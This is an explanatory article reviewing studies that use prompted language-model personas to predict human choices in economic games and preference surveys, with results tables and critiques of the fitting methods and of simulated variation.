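
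Two other sets of prompts not based on a theory failed even in the original game. One listed 20 historical figures, and the fitting gave Julius Caesar 89% of the weight. The other listed the sixteen Myers-Briggs personality types. Their divergences were 2.16 and 2.36, hardly better than with no prompt, and in both variants they did worse. None of these prompts made GPT-4o vary its requests enough for any set of weights to fit the human choices.

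The two variants are not a fully independent test of the level-k prompts, because Arad and Rubinstein had already concluded that a mix of low-level thinkers and random choosers explained all three games, and that conclusion guided the choice of prompts. So Manning and Horton also wrote four new games, with numbers from 1 to 10 or 1 to 7, and recruited 955 people to play. The level-k mixture's error was 53% to 73% lower than that of unprompted GPT-4o. In two of the games, the mixture predicted the new players' choices better than the students' choices in the corresponding original games did.

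### A test on 1,500 games

The largest test used a family of 883,320 games that vary the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rule for winning it. In some, both players get the bonus if their numbers add up to an even total. Manning and Horton drew 1,500 games at random, so they can generalise to the whole family, but not to games outside it. They published their plan and GPT-4o's answers before collecting the human choices. After exclusions, the data covered 4,249 people, who each played one of 1,490 games.

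They compared the level-k mixture, with its old weights, to three main benchmarks: unprompted GPT-4o, a Nash equilibrium (in which neither player would gain by changing only their own strategy) and the cognitive hierarchy model. That model assumes that some players choose at random, others choose the best response to them, others respond to a mix of both, and so on. The researchers had not originally planned the comparison with this model, but added it after readers of an earlier version suggested it.

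An equilibrium often gives zero probability to choices that some people make. Manning and Horton dealt with this by assuming that players choose at random 20% of the time, and repeated the analysis with other percentages. They made no such adjustment to the cognitive hierarchy model, which already includes random players. The table shows how much more probability the level-k mixture gave to people's actual choices, as a geometric average:

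| Compared with | 5% random play | 20% random play | 30% random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted GPT-4o | 1.95 times | 1.54 times | 1.41 times |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 1.35 times | 1.48 times | 1.51 times |
| Equilibrium | 2.52 times | 1.38 times | 1.18 times |
| Equal probability for every number | 1.11 times | 1.22 times | 1.24 times |

The mixture beats every benchmark at every setting, which is impressive for weights fitted to 108 people in one game. But the last row shows that the benchmarks are weak. At 20% random play, giving every number the same probability predicts people's choices better than the equilibrium, the cognitive hierarchy model or unprompted GPT-4o. The mixture's advantage over equal probabilities grows as the researchers add random play, so its predictions are too confident.

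The older theories are better at predicting the single most likely choice. The equilibrium's top prediction matched the person's choice 30% of the time and the cognitive hierarchy model's did 29% of the time, compared with 24% for the mixture and 17% for unprompted GPT-4o. The cognitive hierarchy model used a parameter from earlier literature, whereas the mixture's weights came from a closely related game. Fitting that parameter to the same 108 students would make the comparison fairer. A better control than unprompted GPT-4o would be GPT-4o with only the opening line of the level-k prompts, which describes the model as a human being with cognitive biases.

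### Social preferences on a scale of 1 to 10

An appendix applies the same approach to social preferences. Horton's original prompts told a model to care only about one thing, but here the prompt rates the agent from 1 to 10 on efficiency, self-interest and inequity aversion. Manning and Horton looked for three agents whose combined choices matched those of people in Charness and Rabin's six dictator games. The best of the 20 combinations they tried was this:

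| Agent | Efficiency | Self-interest | Inequity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 2 |

They validated these agents on 20 of Charness and Rabin's two-stage games, in which the first player either chooses a division or lets the second player choose between two others. Each error below is the average gap, in percentage points, between the share of agents and the share of people choosing an option. The last column gives the error of a player who tosses a coin, calculated from the published human choices.

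| Games | No prompt | Three fitted agents | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six dictator games, used for fitting | 42 | 20 | 23 |
| Two-stage games, first player | 52 | 17 | 21 |
| Two-stage games, second player | 29 | 15 | 27 |

Only the second player's choices are good evidence that the agents capture something about human social preferences. Elsewhere, most of the improvement comes from the agents no longer predicting worse than a coin flip. In eight new three-player games with 494 people, the error fell from 26 to 21 points, but people split fairly evenly in seven of those games, so predicting a 50/50 split might well have had a lower error.

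As a control, Manning and Horton replaced the three traits with fondness for the television show *New Girl*, passion for taxidermy and swimming ability. No combination of these traits fitted the dictator games better than using no prompt.

### A simulated global survey

*Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* reports the largest test of demographic personas for economic preferences. Seven models answered the Global Preference Survey in place of about 70,000 people in 74 countries, out of the roughly 80,000 who had taken it. The survey measured risk-taking, patience, altruism, trust, and positive and negative reciprocity (rewarding kindness and punishing unfairness). Each prompt, usually in the local language, gave one person's age, gender, region, country and self-rated cognitive skill. One of the models also answered an English-only version.

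Within countries, people's predicted and actual preferences were positively correlated in 99% of combinations of country and model for risk-taking, 97% for patience and 93% for altruism. For trust, the figure was 51%, no better than chance. The relationships were also weak. When the researchers regressed actual preferences on predicted ones, the average coefficient was 0.09, and it fell to 0.02 once they controlled for gender, age and cognitive skill. The models therefore added little to what average differences between demographic groups already predict, which is unsurprising because the prompts contained almost no other information about the person.

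The models also exaggerated some group differences. On average, all of them overstated how much more altruistic women were than men. The gap was about 0.1 standard deviations in the real survey and 0.42 for GPT-4o.

Results for countries were much worse. The researchers tried to reproduce 35 published correlations between a country's average preferences and its other characteristics, counting a success when the correlation had the right sign and was significant at the 10% level. GPT-4o reproduced 13, and GPT-4o mini, prompted in local languages, reproduced one. Chance alone would produce a success about 5% of the time, or nearly two in 35 attempts. One of the published findings is that people in richer countries are more patient, with a correlation of 0.63. The correlation was 0.29 in GPT-4o's answers and −0.29 in GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

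The models consistently gave the wrong countries the higher scores. Random noise doesn't explain this, because averages from two halves of a simulated population correlated at 0.99. Newer models have similar trouble with related questions. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the World Values Survey. Naming a country often changed their answers substantially, but not always towards the answers of people in that country.

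### Where the variation disappears

The simulated people were also too much alike. On average, those in a given country had about a quarter as many different scores as real respondents, and about a tenth as many for altruism. DeepSeek V3 gave every simulated person in Botswana the same altruism score. The human counts are somewhat inflated because the survey filled in missing answers with estimates, but it could not do this for trust, which is measured by a single question. Even for trust, the most varied model used about 7 of the 11 possible answers.

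Some loss of variation is unavoidable when a model gives its best guess for each person. If Y is a preference and X the facts in the prompt, then

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y|X]) + E[Var(Y|X)].

The first term is the variation between groups with different X, and the second is the variation among people with the same X. The best possible guess from X reproduces only the first. *The Nature and Predictive Power of Preferences*, which reports the original survey, found that preferences vary even more between individuals than between countries. If age, gender, skill and country explain 20% of the variation in patience, the best guesses will contain only 20% of it. Simulating a realistic population requires random draws from the people who fit each description, which makes the prediction for any one person worse.

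### Personas and risk attitudes

In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) tested whether a persona produces the risk attitude expected of its demographic group. They gave 400 personas, written by another model, to Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Each model classified the persona's attitude to risk, divided $10 between shares and government bonds as that persona, and chose between gambles and sure amounts. They estimated prospect theory parameters from the gambles. In the results below, α is the curvature of the value of gains (1 is a straight line, and lower values mean more caution) and λ is the weight on losses relative to gains.

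| | Llama 3, men | Llama 3, women | OLMo 2, men | OLMo 2, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as risk-averse | 24.5% | 94.5% | 16% | 90% |
| Amount in shares | $6.33 | $5.11 | $7.13 | $6.50 |
| α | 1.218 | 1.219 | 1.005 | 1.005 |
| λ | 0.52 | 0.49 | 1.03 | 1.04 |

The gap between men and women is very large in the classifications, modest in the investments and absent in the gambles. Similarly, older personas are more cautious in the first two tasks but not in the third.

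Liu and colleagues suggest that the models could not carry the persona into a complex task. OLMo 2's results may have a simpler explanation. The prompt stated each gamble's expected value, and a model that accepts any sure amount above that value will get parameters close to 1 whatever the persona, as OLMo 2 did. Llama 3's estimates need another explanation. Its λ of about one half means that losses count for less than gains, the opposite of what researchers usually find in people.

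The classifications go in the expected direction but are far too extreme. Women in the Global Preference Survey were about 0.18 standard deviations less willing to take risks than men. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, about 43% of women are more willing to take risks than the average man. Llama 3 labelled 4% of the women risk-loving, compared with 44% of the men.

Liu and colleagues then trained models to express the attitude that fits each persona, and they report better results in complex tasks. However, they took the target attitudes from the same kind of classification. A model that learned them perfectly would treat at least nine in ten women as risk-averse, so matching these targets doesn't show that a model matches people.

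### When the population fits but the prompts do not

A mixture of prompts can predict a population even if the individual prompts do not induce the preferences they name. The fitting formula uses only the choices each prompt produces, not the prompt's wording. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the model gave generously when told to be selfish and kept the money when told to be fair. The fitting would swap the two weights, and the predictions in both games would be just as good. *Prompts to Proxies* (2025) openly relies on this, treating its agents as components whose weighted sum reproduces a population's survey answers.

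Manning and Horton's weights suggest a real, milder case. Of the 108 students, 6.5% requested 20 shekels, and the level-0 prompt, under which agents should always request 20, also received a weight of 6.5%. If those agents always did and the mixture matched the human share, the other agents almost never requested 20. Yet the prompt for levels 0 to 5 had 34% of the weight, and would have added almost 6 percentage points to the share requesting 20 if the model had used all six levels equally. GPT-4o probably skipped level 0 under that prompt, and the fitting compensated by giving weight to the level-0 prompt.

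Some of the social preference prompts don't make clear what the agent should do. Agent 1 has the highest rating for both self-interest and inequity aversion, but in the dictator game Barc8 these motives favour different options. The prompt doesn't specify which motive should take priority, so this agent's choices can't confirm that it has either preference.

A model can predict people's choices well even when the prompt names no preference. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 and a sample of Americans chose which of two life stories they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. A model can achieve this by always picking the more popular life. If 70% of people prefer one life, such a model agrees with a person 70% of the time, while two random people agree 58%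 of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

A simulated population may match the distribution of people's answers to every question and still consist of implausible individuals. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that persona prompts and fine-tuning both failed to reproduce the correlations between people's answers to different survey questions, although fine-tuning came closer than persona prompts to the distribution of answers to each question.

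Two further tests would help show whether the prompts predict choices because of the construct they name. One is to compare each prompt's choices, before any weighting, with those its theory predicts. An agent that varies between levels 1, 2 and 3 should request 19, 18 or 17 in the original game. If the bonus instead goes to a player who requests exactly two shekels less than the other, the same agent should request 18, 16 or 14. The 1,500 games include rules of this kind, so Manning and Horton could run this test on the answers they already have.

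The other test matches prompts to particular people. A researcher could measure the guilt parameter β of many people with a series of dictator games, put each person's value into a prompt, and predict that person's choices in different games. The researcher would then shuffle the prompts among the people and predict again. For example, in an ordinary dictator game, a person with a β of 0.2 should keep everything and a person with a β of 0.6 should give half. Swapping their prompts leaves the predicted distribution of choices unchanged but makes the prediction for each person wrong.

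If the matched prompts predict no better than the shuffled ones, the prompts may have failed to induce the preference, or β may be a poor guide to those people's later choices. Predicting the same choices directly from Fehr and Schmidt's formula would help distinguish these explanations. If the formula predicts the choices well and the matched prompts do not, β was measured well enough and the prompts did not induce the preference.
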